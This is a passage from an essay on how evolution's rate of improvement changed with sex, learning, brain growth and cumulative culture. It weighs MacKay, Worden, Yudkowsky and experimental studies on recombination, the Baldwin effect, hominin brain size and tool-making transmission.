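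Perhaps few species that mate in every generation are near the limit. Weissman and Barton place fruit flies well below it, though they call the underlying estimates very uncertain. More recombination would therefore probably do little to speed up adaptation in a species like the fruit fly. Interference may matter more in species that recombine less often. Weissman and Barton cite an estimate that it slows HIV's adaptation about fourfold during long-term infection.

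### The dispute over bits per generation

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay gave a surprisingly large estimate of how much sex could speed up evolution under ideal conditions. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) quotes his model and tries to refute it.

In MacKay's model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and only the fitter half survives. If G is 100 million and the genomes start out random, individuals average 50 million good positions, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good positions.

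With recombination, the next generation can gain about as much again. Two parents with equally high scores have their good positions in different places, so their children's scores vary widely and selection can act on those differences. Without recombination, all new differences must come from mutation. Once a genome is better than random, most mutations make it worse, and the population gains no more than about one good position per generation. Counting each good position as a bit, MacKay concluded that recombining populations can gain on the order of the square root of G bits per generation, compared with about one bit for populations that rely on mutation alone.

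In 1995 Robert Worden, now at University College London, had derived a far stricter limit. If each pair of parents has N offspring, his maximum is about log₂(N ÷ 2) bits per generation, or one bit for four offspring. His bits measure how far selection has narrowed the range of visible traits. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. He argued that the limit holds with or without sex, though he accepts that his proof was not rigorous.

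Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* also stated that the one-bit limit applies to sexual species. This is in some tension with his later choice of sex as the archetypal improvement to evolution. If sexual and asexual species have the same limit, sex can only have helped species get closer to it.

Worden makes two objections to MacKay. One is that the number of good positions is not a meaningful measure of information. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, offers a better measure, which he explains with a thought experiment. A prisoner can send messages only by breeding flies in her cell and releasing them. Her friend catches one fly and reads its genome. The information that selection has put into the genome is the amount she can send this way. If slightly more than half of the positions are good, the formula is:

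information in bits ≈ (2 ÷ ln 2) × G × (fraction of good positions − ½)²

By this measure, the 4,000 good positions gained in the first generation of MacKay's model contain only about half a bit of information. But the information grows with the square of the number of good positions beyond those in a random genome. After 100 generations, the average genome has 400,000 extra good positions, which contain about 4,600 bits. Under Worden's limit of one bit per generation, they could contain at most 100. So Worden is right that MacKay's way of counting exaggerates the early gains, but correcting it does not restore the limit.

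The other objection is that fitness is not a simple sum of separate contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so one failure can ruin the chain. Eyes and brains also need parts that fit together. Worden says fitness is, at the very least, a product of many terms, so it is zero if any term is zero.

Recombination still helps when the effects of gene variants multiply. In the simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each good variant multiplied fitness by the same factor, and recombination let the population maintain far more information for a given amount of selection. The difficulty arises when a variant is useful only in combination with particular others.

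Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show how much such dependence can matter by comparing two extreme cases for a genome of 5 million positions that starts out random. If each position affects fitness independently, mutation and selection eventually reach the best genome, changing about 75% of the positions. If every position affects how all the others work, the population stops improving after about 17 useful mutations, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Almost the entire genome is then still random, so selection has added very little information. MacKay's model is close to the first extreme.

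Worden illustrates his position with an innovation that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. He divides it into ten steps of four bits, each with a 2% advantage. A step takes about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population, so the whole innovation takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He cannot see how sex could shorten this, since it does not make a fitter variant spread faster.

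But the figure of 1,300 generations assumes that the ten variants spread one after another. If each is useful separately, recombination lets them spread at the same time, as Fisher and Muller proposed, and the innovation takes about 130 generations. Four such innovations spreading together would gain more than one bit per generation. Worden's calculation holds if each variant is useless without the previous one, and the two sides disagree about whether that is so.

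Experiments could help settle the disagreement between MacKay and Worden by measuring how much a gene variant's effect changes from one genome to another, particularly for variants under selection. Weissman and Barton note that, for many measurable traits, a model in which many genes each make a small, separate contribution predicts the response to breeding well. This supports MacKay's view for adjustments to existing traits, but Worden's objection has more force for new organs and biochemical pathways. MacKay's model also starts with half of all positions in the genome already good, so it leaves out the time mutation needs to supply the useful variants.

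Hledík and colleagues' upper bound on how fast information can accumulate is only twice as high for sexual populations as for asexual ones. A large advantage for sex would therefore require sexual populations to get much closer to their bound than asexual populations get to theirs.

Recombination has a clearer advantage in keeping information. As the last section described, it can raise the limit on how much information a population can keep from an amount proportional to 1 ÷ u to one proportional to 1 ÷ u², where u is the mutation rate. Watkins, who derived both results, calculates that an asexual population could match this only if its size grew exponentially with 1 ÷ u, which he calls infeasible at low mutation rates. Like MacKay, he assumes that genes contribute separately to fitness. He also assumes that every offspring draws its genes from the whole population. In simulations with two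 parents, the sexual advantage was somewhat smaller but still large.

### Why faster adaptation does not explain sex

The long-run benefits of sex don't by themselves explain why it evolved, because natural selection favours what helps now, and sexual females leave fewer daughters than asexual ones. Brown University's *Evolution of Sex* shows this with simple arithmetic. Suppose every female lays k eggs and a fraction S of them survive. An asexual female leaves kS daughters, who can all lay eggs. A sexual female leaves the same number of offspring, but half are sons. All else being equal, an asexual mutant's line doubles its numbers relative to the sexual females in each generation. It could go from one female in 1,000 to about half of all females in ten generations, long before faster adaptation made much difference.

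This disadvantage doesn't apply to every sexual species. Yeast has two mating types of similar size instead of males and females, and the first sexual organisms were probably also single cells without distinct males. But they still had to find partners and spend time mating. Sex also breaks up combinations of genes that earlier selection has favoured. In the virus described above, most new pairs of useful mutations would have been no better than a single mutation, and some would have been worse.

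A gene that increases recombination also tends to become separated from the good combinations it helps to create, and it benefits from them only while it stays with them. Weissman and Barton note that on a long chromosome this would seem to leave the gene with very little benefit. Yet recombination rates rise in populations under artificial selection, and simulations suggest that selection for more recombination can be strong when many genes are evolving at once. Faster adaptation may therefore help to maintain recombination, but this does not explain how recombination began.

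Sex may have started because it had some immediate use. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) mentions the repair of DNA when both strands have broken, but describes such benefits as unlikely to explain by themselves why sex has lasted. Recombination can also arise without benefiting the species, as exchange between bacteria shows. The F plasmid carries genes for its own transfer and can spread even though it slows its host's growth by about 7%. When it takes some of the host's genes along, it produces recombination as a by-product.

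### Whether sex began a new epoch

Genes were moving between organisms long before sexual reproduction appeared. Bacteria pick up DNA from their surroundings and get it from viruses and plasmids. They usually acquire only a few genes at a time, from a single donor, whereas sexual parents each contribute half of their offspring's genes. But Cooper found that even this limited exchange can speed up adaptation. The ancestors of sexual lineages probably already had some recombination, and sex made it far more regular and thorough. Treating sex as a single change from no recombination to full recombination therefore exaggerates the difference it made.

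The date when sex evolved is also uncertain. Sexual species occur throughout the eukaryotes, so their common ancestor probably reproduced sexually. The oldest fossils that palaeontologists generally accept as sexual are of *Bangiomorpha*, a red alga from a little over a billion years ago. The first widely accepted animal fossils are less than 600 million years old, more than 400 million years younger than *Bangiomorpha*. The gap between sex and animals is longer if sex began with the first eukaryotes.

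That is a long delay for a change that supposedly started a faster epoch. Sex may still have been necessary for animals, but its effects may have depended on other developments, such as multicellular bodies or more oxygen in the sea. If so, sex alone does not explain the later burst of new animal forms, and many sexual lineages remained single-celled throughout. Fossils also cannot show whether the first sexual populations adapted faster than their asexual relatives, because they record changes in form but not in growth rate, where the gain occurred in the laboratory experiments.

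## Brains and learning within a lifetime

Sex changes how natural selection searches, while a brain that learns adds a second, much faster search inside each animal. A bird that tries a new way of opening a nut every ten seconds makes 1,000 attempts in under three hours. Selection can test many variants at once, one in each animal, but every round takes a generation.

What the bird learns does not enter its genes. Unless other birds copy the trick, it disappears when the bird dies, and the bird's young start again from nothing. This is why *Optimization and the Singularity* gives animal brains only a small part in the history of optimization, as "pieces but not players". Each species could also make only a narrow range of things. Worden points out that trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to process what they saw. Fast search had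 therefore existed for half a billion years before humans appeared, which suggests that it was not enough on its own to change the pace.

It may have had some effect even so, because learning can influence which genes spread without any animal passing on what it learned.

### Learning as a guide to selection

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could steer evolution in this way, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case to show how large the effect could be. Each simulated organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements was useful. An arrangement with 19 correct connections gave no more advantage than one with none, so selection alone could do no better than random search.

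Each connection had its own gene, which came in three variants. One variant made the connection, another left it out, and the third installed a switch that the individual could set by learning. The population had 1,000 individuals, each with up to 1,000 learning trials in its lifetime. In each trial an individual set all its switches at random, and it kept the settings if they produced the useful network. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it tended to leave, up to 20 times as many as an individual that never succeeded.

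Suppose an individual has the right genes for ten connections and switches for the other ten. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, so 1,000 random trials give the individual about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Replacing one switch with a correct gene halves the number of settings, so a descendant with eleven correct genes will usually succeed sooner and leave more offspring. An individual with even one wrong gene can never succeed. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to an incomplete set of genes that would otherwise be useless until it was complete.

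With learning, the simulated population found the network after far fewer individuals than the million or so that guessing would take. Without learning, it never found the network, and even if one individual had got all 20 genes right by chance, mating would probably have broken up the combination. Learning let offspring that inherited only some of the right genes work out the rest of the network.

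Hinton and Nowlan conclude that, on a problem like this, one learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing a new organism. But the organism must already be able to recognize success. Where each small genetic improvement helps by itself, selection can make progress without learning, and the Baldwin effect matters little. Hinton and Nowlan leave open which kind of problem is more common in nature. MacKay and Worden disagree about a similar question. When a reader raised the Baldwin effect in 2008, Yudkowsky called it "cute, but probably nowhere near as significant as sex or science".

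Learning can also slow evolution down, as it does in the same simulation. An individual with 17 genes right and three switches needs about eight of its 1,000 trials to find the network. Because it learns the rest so quickly, it leaves less than 1% fewer offspring than an individual with all 20 genes right, so selection hardly favours getting the last three right.

Whether learning speeds up or slows down evolution depends on which genotypes benefit most from it. Suppose that without learning one genotype leaves 12 offspring and another leaves 10, an advantage of 20%. If learning adds eight offspring to each, the advantage falls to 11% and the better genotype spreads more slowly. If learning raises the numbers to 18 and 12, the advantage rises to 50%. In the simulations of *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), evolution was fastest with a moderate amount of learning and slower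 with too much or none.

### Whether large-brained animals evolve faster

In the early 1980s the biochemist Allan Wilson and his colleagues suggested that large brains speed up evolution because animals with new habits face new selection pressures. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes their example, the English birds that learned to open milk bottles. Birds can digest the fat in milk but not the sugar. A mutation that let them digest the sugar would be useless to most birds, but it would spread quickly among those that open bottles.

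Wilson's group supported the idea by comparing a few large groups of animals, such as songbirds with other birds. In *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, Hansen, Bolstad and Tsuboi (2021) regard that evidence "only as crudely suggestive", because such groups differ in many other ways. They tested the idea on 645 bird species, using eight measures of beak shape. In species with twice the brain mass, five of the measures evolved 25% to 88% faster, and the other three evolved at essentially the same rate. Those three included the measure on which beaks vary most, from stout to pointed.

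These estimates are sensitive to assumptions. When Hansen and colleagues changed their assumption about how brain mass affects the rate, the largest estimate fell from 88% to 34%. Brain size relative to body size had little effect in any version, so some other feature of large birds may be responsible.

Relative brain size does seem to affect how often lineages split. In *Larger brains spur species diversification in birds*, Sayol, Lapiedra and colleagues (2019) used existing brain measurements from 1,917 species and found that lineages with large brains for their bodies had diversified faster. The result held when they accounted for diet, habitat, migration and life on islands, which they could do for 1,701 species. One of their two methods is prone to false positives, but the other gave the same result. They attribute the effect mainly to more new species forming, and less to a lower risk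 of extinction. Sol, Stirling and Lefebvre (2005) had already found that northern perching birds with relatively large brains tend to have more subspecies.

The number of species is a poor measure of optimization velocity, though. Birds with flexible behavior may spread to more places, where their populations become isolated and diverge into separate species without any of them becoming better designed.

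Primates show a similar pattern. *Macroevolutionary trends of brain mass in Primates* (Melchionna, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) covers 317 living and extinct species and reports more speciation and less extinction among those with larger brains, even without the human line. In mammals generally, however, some studies have linked large brains to a higher risk of extinction, perhaps because large-brained animals mature slowly. A large brain can speed up learning, but it can also slow down selection, because animals that mature slowly have fewer generations per century.

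None of this looks like a new epoch, and to that extent the evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim. But recombination also produced only modest gains in Cooper's bacteria. Although fitness in bacteria and beak shape in birds aren't comparable quantities, these studies give little reason to rank learning far below sex.

### The growth of the human brain

The brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500 in three million years, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a volume of about 350 cubic centimetres seven million years ago and a peak average of 1,499 late in the Old Stone Age. Brains have shrunk somewhat since then, during the period when technology changed fastest.

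Brain growth like this is rare but not unique to humans. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) compared 1,504 mammal species in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* and found that relative brain mass changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as in mammals generally. It changed 21 times as fast in a small African mouse and 16 times as fast on the branch leading to living elephants. Only primates, carnivores and rodents showed a lasting trend towards larger relative brains. The trend was strongest in primates, where it has run for more than 55 million years.

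The human brain also has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. In 2009 a team that included the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported an average of 86 billion neurons in four adult male brains, after dissolving the tissue and counting cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Humans therefore inherited their dense packing of neurons from much earlier primates. The wiring could still have changed a great deal, because neuron counts do not measure how neurons connect.

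### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Yudkowsky uses this history in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to argue that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, and selection was roughly constant, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

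One objection is that nobody chose these species to mark equal gains. Yudkowsky answers that brain size, tools, traces of fire and throat anatomy all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace. Studies of brain size disagree about the details. Melchionna and colleagues found a steady trend in hominins, while *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* and *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found an acceleration. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* emphasizes long periods with no change. None reports the steady slowdown that Yudkowsky wants to rule out, though a larger skull is only indirect evidence of a better mind.

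He also argues from hominins' lack of close competitors. If each step had been much harder than the last, chimpanzees should have had time to nearly catch up while hominins struggled with the next one. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none has left all the others far behind.

Yudkowsky's other main inference concerns marginal returns, meaning what an animal gains from one more unit of brain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Selection should roughly balance the body's uses of energy, so that a little more would bring the same benefit in the brain as in the immune system. If a mutation improved the wiring so that the brain could do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better wiring had made additional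 neurons more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. Larger brains would in turn have made further improvements in wiring more valuable.

He accepts that this shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. He also thinks the returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

The inference has a gap, because selection can favour larger brains for several reasons. Brains should grow until, for one more unit of brain:

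extra thinking × offspring gained per unit of thinking = offspring lost by paying for it

Better wiring raises the first term. But brains will also grow if thinking becomes more useful or energy becomes easier to get, even with the same wiring.

### Food, culture and changing selection

Energy clearly limits brain size. Brain tissue uses about ten times as much energy as the same amount of other tissue, and in a sample of 572 mammals, Venditti and colleagues found that metabolic rate helped to predict brain size even after allowing for body size. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) linked brain size in primates to both diet and social life. A richer diet could therefore have let hominin brains grow even if each extra neuron added less than the one before. But a richer diet alone does not explain why so much of the energy went to the brain, because it would help every organ,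 and human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains while human bodies are nowhere near four times as large.

Culture could explain that. Once other people have skills worth copying, a brain that can learn more of them brings a larger benefit. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* plots the complexity of stone tools against brain size from 3.2 million to 10,000 years ago, and the two rise together. That fits the idea that culture made large brains more beneficial, but it fits equally well if larger brains came first and better tools followed. Yudkowsky recognizes a related problem, which is that humans can outdo chimpanzees because they think better, communicate better or are more numerous, and credit given to one of these causes cannot also be given to another.

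A third explanation is that selection changed direction. *My thoughts on takeoff speeds* describes a version by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which evolution was hardly selecting for general intelligence until recently. On this view, chimpanzees were not being selected for general intelligence, and hominin intelligence rose quickly once selection began to favour it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument. It undermines the premise that selection was constant, since later steps could have needed far more selection without taking more time.

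Yudkowsky had considered this in 2013, and even imagined a thousandfold increase in selection on brains. He replied that each mutation still has to spread. A mutation with a smaller advantage is more likely to disappear by chance, and it spreads more slowly. Spreading through a population of N takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations, where s is the mutation's advantage. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading to everyone and takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable to their carriers, brain evolution would have stalled.

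This shows that the mutations kept increasing the number of offspring, but each could have added less to intelligence than the last. Someone slightly cleverer than their rivals for mates may have many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could inflate the benefits in this way, and Worden thinks language evolved through displays of intelligence to potential mates. We therefore cannot tell from the fossil record how hard each step was. The record better supports Yudkowsky's more limited claim that human intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware, since brains grew about fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

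### How much new design two million years could add

Yudkowsky thinks that better algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so simply enlarging the brain would not have taken five million years. Worden reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on his speed limit on evolution.

He estimates that animals with brains have gone through about 100 million generations. If selection added a tenth of a bit of brain design in each generation, the total would be 10 million bits, which he treats as a rough upper limit for any animal brain. Rapid brain growth in the human line lasted about two million years, less than 1% of the time brains have been evolving. Even allowing for stronger selection in that period, he concludes that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is unique to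 humans. On this view, humans mainly have more circuits, with few new kinds.

His figure of 10,000 generations for two million years of the human line is too low, because it would make each generation 200 years long. At 20 to 25 years each, there would be 80,000 to 100,000 generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation, that allows up to 10,000 bits of new brain design, or 0.1% of his ceiling. At a full bit per generation it allows about 1%, so the correction does not undermine his conclusion.

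If Worden is right, modest changes to an existing primate brain, together with many more neurons, were enough to produce human thought. That would support Yudkowsky's claim that no enormous design effort separates apes from humans. But it would count against his view that the gains came mostly from better algorithms, unless a few small changes to the wiring had very large effects. Culture would also have to account for more of humanity's later progress.

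If Worden's limit is wrong, evolution could have added much more new design to the human brain. If a tenth of the 600 bits per generation in Hledík and colleagues' example went into the brain, 100,000 generations could add 6 million bits, more than half of Worden's ceiling for a whole brain. Real populations probably gained far less, but the range is so wide that we can infer little about how much redesign humans needed from how long they took to evolve. Even a gain of 6 million bits could be a small share of the total, because the looser limit would also apply to the preceding 500 million years of brain evolution.

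## Language and cumulative culture

People learn most of their skills from others, and over many generations this can produce things that nobody could have invented alone, such as kayaks and well-made bows. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Unlike learning within a single lifetime, it lets a search for better designs continue after the searcher dies.

Researchers explain the human jump in two ways. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, natural selection made individuals better at planning and at reasoning about causes, which let them design better tools. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, copying mattered most. People of ordinary ability make small improvements, often without understanding them, and others copy the improvements accurately enough for them to last. The cultural explanation implies a much clearer change of optimizer, because copying would have given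 humans a second system of inheritance alongside their genes, whereas greater individual cleverness would simply have continued the growth of the brain.

### How a ratchet works

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward but cannot slip back. Suppose a toolmaker finds a way to strike sharper flakes from a stone, and others learn it. Several generations later, someone who already makes sharp flakes thinks of fixing one to a handle. If the method had died with its inventor, this person would have had to rediscover it first, and would probably never have thought of adding a handle.

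How much culture accumulates depends on how long skills last. If a group keeps a skill from one generation to the next with probability p, the skill lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) generations on average. That average is 10 generations when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99.

Now suppose someone improves the skill in 2% of generations in each of two groups. If one group loses the skill in 10% of generations, its chance of improving the skill before losing it is about one in six. If the other group has a better memory and loses the skill in only 1% of generations, its chance is about two in three. The chance of five improvements before a loss is then about one in 7,800 for the first group and one in eight for the second, although people in both groups are equally inventive.

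A small change in individual learning can make this difference. If ten young people try to learn a skill and each has a 20% chance of succeeding, all ten fail in about 11% of generations, so the skill lasts about nine generations. If each learner's chance rises to 37%, it lasts about 100. Doubling the number of learners at the original 20% chance makes it last about 87.

Accurate copying preserves bad changes as well as good ones, so learners also have to prefer the better versions. They can do this by copying whoever seems most successful, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture* explains.

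### Copying against invention

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to compare the importance of copying and inventiveness. Each simulated culture began with two of the ten simple traits that people could invent from nothing. At each of 5,000 steps, someone invented another simple trait, combined two existing traits or modified one, or the group lost a trait. The group tended to lose its least useful traits first. The researchers varied the probabilities of these four events, using the loss rate to represent poor copying.

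Complex culture built up only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it became much richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in a combined measure of how many traits a culture had and how complex and useful they were. The rate of combination accounted for 30% and the rate of modification for about 10%, while the rate of new invention had no significant effect. These percentages overlap because the four rates were probabilities that had to sum to one.

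Part of this result follows from the set-up, because a culture loses traits faster than it gains them when more than half of all events are losses. But loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently. The model was also unlikely to show that invention was important, because its inventors can create only simple traits from scratch. Lewis and Laland accept this restriction because they see little historical evidence of complex inventions that came from nothing. They also note that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy.

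Lewis and Laland also ran their simulation assuming that a culture with more traits produces more events per year. With the loss rate at 0.4, cultures that often combined and modified traits grew exponentially, while those that relied more on new invention levelled off, probably because they ran out of simple traits to invent. So once copying is good enough, what Yudkowsky calls a rising slope can speed up cultural growth with no further change to the optimizer.

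### What children do that apes do not

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same set of tests. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, and others were about other individuals, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. If humans were simply cleverer than other apes, the children should have done better on both kinds.

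The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores gave no sign of a single general intelligence behind all the tasks. They conclude that greater brainpower alone does not explain the difference between humans and apes.

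The comparison between the children and the apes has limits. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to learn from another species. The children were also still early in their development, and human adults reason about tools far better than any chimpanzee. The results therefore show that humans gain an advantage in social skills early, but they don't rule out a later advantage in physical reasoning.

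In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups could build on their own solutions to a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys received carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children aged three and four received increasingly attractive stickers.

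| Species | Time each group had | Reached stage 2 but not 3 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.5 hours | 4 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 of 33 | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchins | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The children taught one another 23 times, always in words, and gave away stickers 215 times. The researchers saw no comparable teaching and no gifts of food in the other species. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had received no teaching or gifts and had not mostly copied others. In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve the whole box, but watching her did not help the others much.

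The children may not have needed this help. In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, with nobody to copy, and some reached the last stage within 20 minutes. So the experiment shows how groups of children make progress, but not that they can achieve something no child could do alone. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have shared candy as generously. She also argued that the experiment did not rule out cumulative culture in chimpanzees, which can imitate and may even teach, but take longer to invent and spread a new behaviour.

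### Passing on stone flaking

In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) taught 184 adults to strike sharp flakes from flint with a hammerstone. Hominins needed this skill to make Oldowan tools, which appear in the archaeological record from about 2.9 million years ago according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*.

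Some learners could only examine finished flakes, while others watched someone make them. A third set had a tutor who could slow down or adjust their grip. In the last two sets the tutors could also gesture, or talk freely. Everyone had five minutes to learn and then became the model or tutor for the next person in a chain. The first learners in each chain did as follows:

| Method of learning | Usable flakes made | Usable flakes per 100 strikes |
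|---|---|---|
| Examining flakes | 16 | 3 |
| Watching | 18 | 4 |
| Basic teaching | 20 | 6 |
| Teaching with gestures | 22 | 7 |
| Teaching with speech | 25 | 10 |

Watching was not clearly better than examining the flakes, but speech roughly tripled the success rate per strike. By the fifth learner in a chain, however, all five methods gave similar results. Learners remembered for a while to strike near the edge of the stone, but quickly forgot the correct angle.

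Morgan and colleagues think that the skill would have survived longer if people could have practised between lessons, as real apprentices do for years. They also argue that toolmaking could have driven the evolution of teaching and language. Because each richer form of communication brought a further benefit, selection could have favoured each in turn.

The evidence for a link between toolmaking and language is fairly thin. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* points out that each teaching method had only six to eight cases of a trained tutor teaching a learner. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech in 30 novices and also took their results as support for the link. But all these learners were modern people used to learning through speech, and hominins without language may have been better at learning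 by watching.

### Better wheels without better theories

Copying could produce good designs even if nobody understood them. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex and colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had a sliding weight on each of its four spokes, and its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where its centre of mass lay. Each student had five tries, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and speeds from the last two.

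Across 14 chains of five students, the average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first generation averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about just one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of wheels.

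This is good evidence that a chain of people can improve a design without gaining any understanding of it. But the students did not search blindly. The researcher Olivier Morin points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided settings that would have hurt both acceleration and speed. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that they all knew some physics from school, and that adjusting weights on a screen is quite unlike hunting with poisoned arrows.

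Understanding may also speed up the search. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions a later experiment with the same method in which understanding did speed it up. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people need to know why a technique works when the usual materials run out or conditions change. The earlier experiment could not reveal this benefit because the wheel never changed. Individuals therefore probably reason their way to better guesses, and others preserve the successful ones by copying them.

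### Population size and the Tasmanian case

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that a group needs a minimum number of people before its skills can improve. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or by a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill then changes as follows:

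change per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill increases only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α ÷ β − 0.577), where α is the shortfall of a typical copy, β measures how much the copies vary, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The shortfall is larger for skills that are hard to learn.

The critical number is about 620 learners for a fairly simple skill, with α seven times β, and about 4,550 for a harder one, with α nine times β. A group that shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000 can therefore keep improving the simple skill while the harder one declines. The decline stops only when people settle for a version that is easier to copy. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in Yudkowsky's guess about natural selection.

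Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. He argues that over about 8,000 years Tasmanians lost many useful technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. In his view, this happened because there were too few of them to maintain complex skills without contact with the mainland, not because they had become less able.

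Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that population size matters in this model and others like it only under implausible conditions. For example, learners have to find and copy the best expert in the whole population, whereas children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. They also argued that evidence from archaeology and from living peoples contradicts the models' predictions. Among recent hunter-gatherers, larger groups do not reliably have more complex tools. The Tasmanian losses are partly an inference, because wood and hide rarely survive, and people on the mainland may have adopted some of the missing tools only after the sea had risen.

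Henrich and several colleagues replied that N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than a single band if neighbouring bands trade and intermarry. They also pointed to Pacific islands, where larger and better-connected populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Laboratory studies offer some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that improvements accumulate more easily in larger or partly connected groups.

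The reply about N is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test because archaeologists can only guess how many people exchanged skills. The experiments show that group size can matter, but they don't show that it explains what happened in Tasmania or the timing of any particular advance. If Henrich is right, though, a larger population can turn decline into progress without any change in how people learn. A sudden acceleration in the archaeological record could then come from more resources rather than a new optimizer.

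### Animals that learn what they did not invent

In 2024 two teams reported evidence that animals can learn skills they were unable to invent for themselves, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None solved it in three months. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others later learned the skill.

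Alice Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees, using a box that took two steps to open. Bees without a demonstrator never opened it in up to 24 days. But some bees learned both steps from a trained partner, although the first step brought them no reward.

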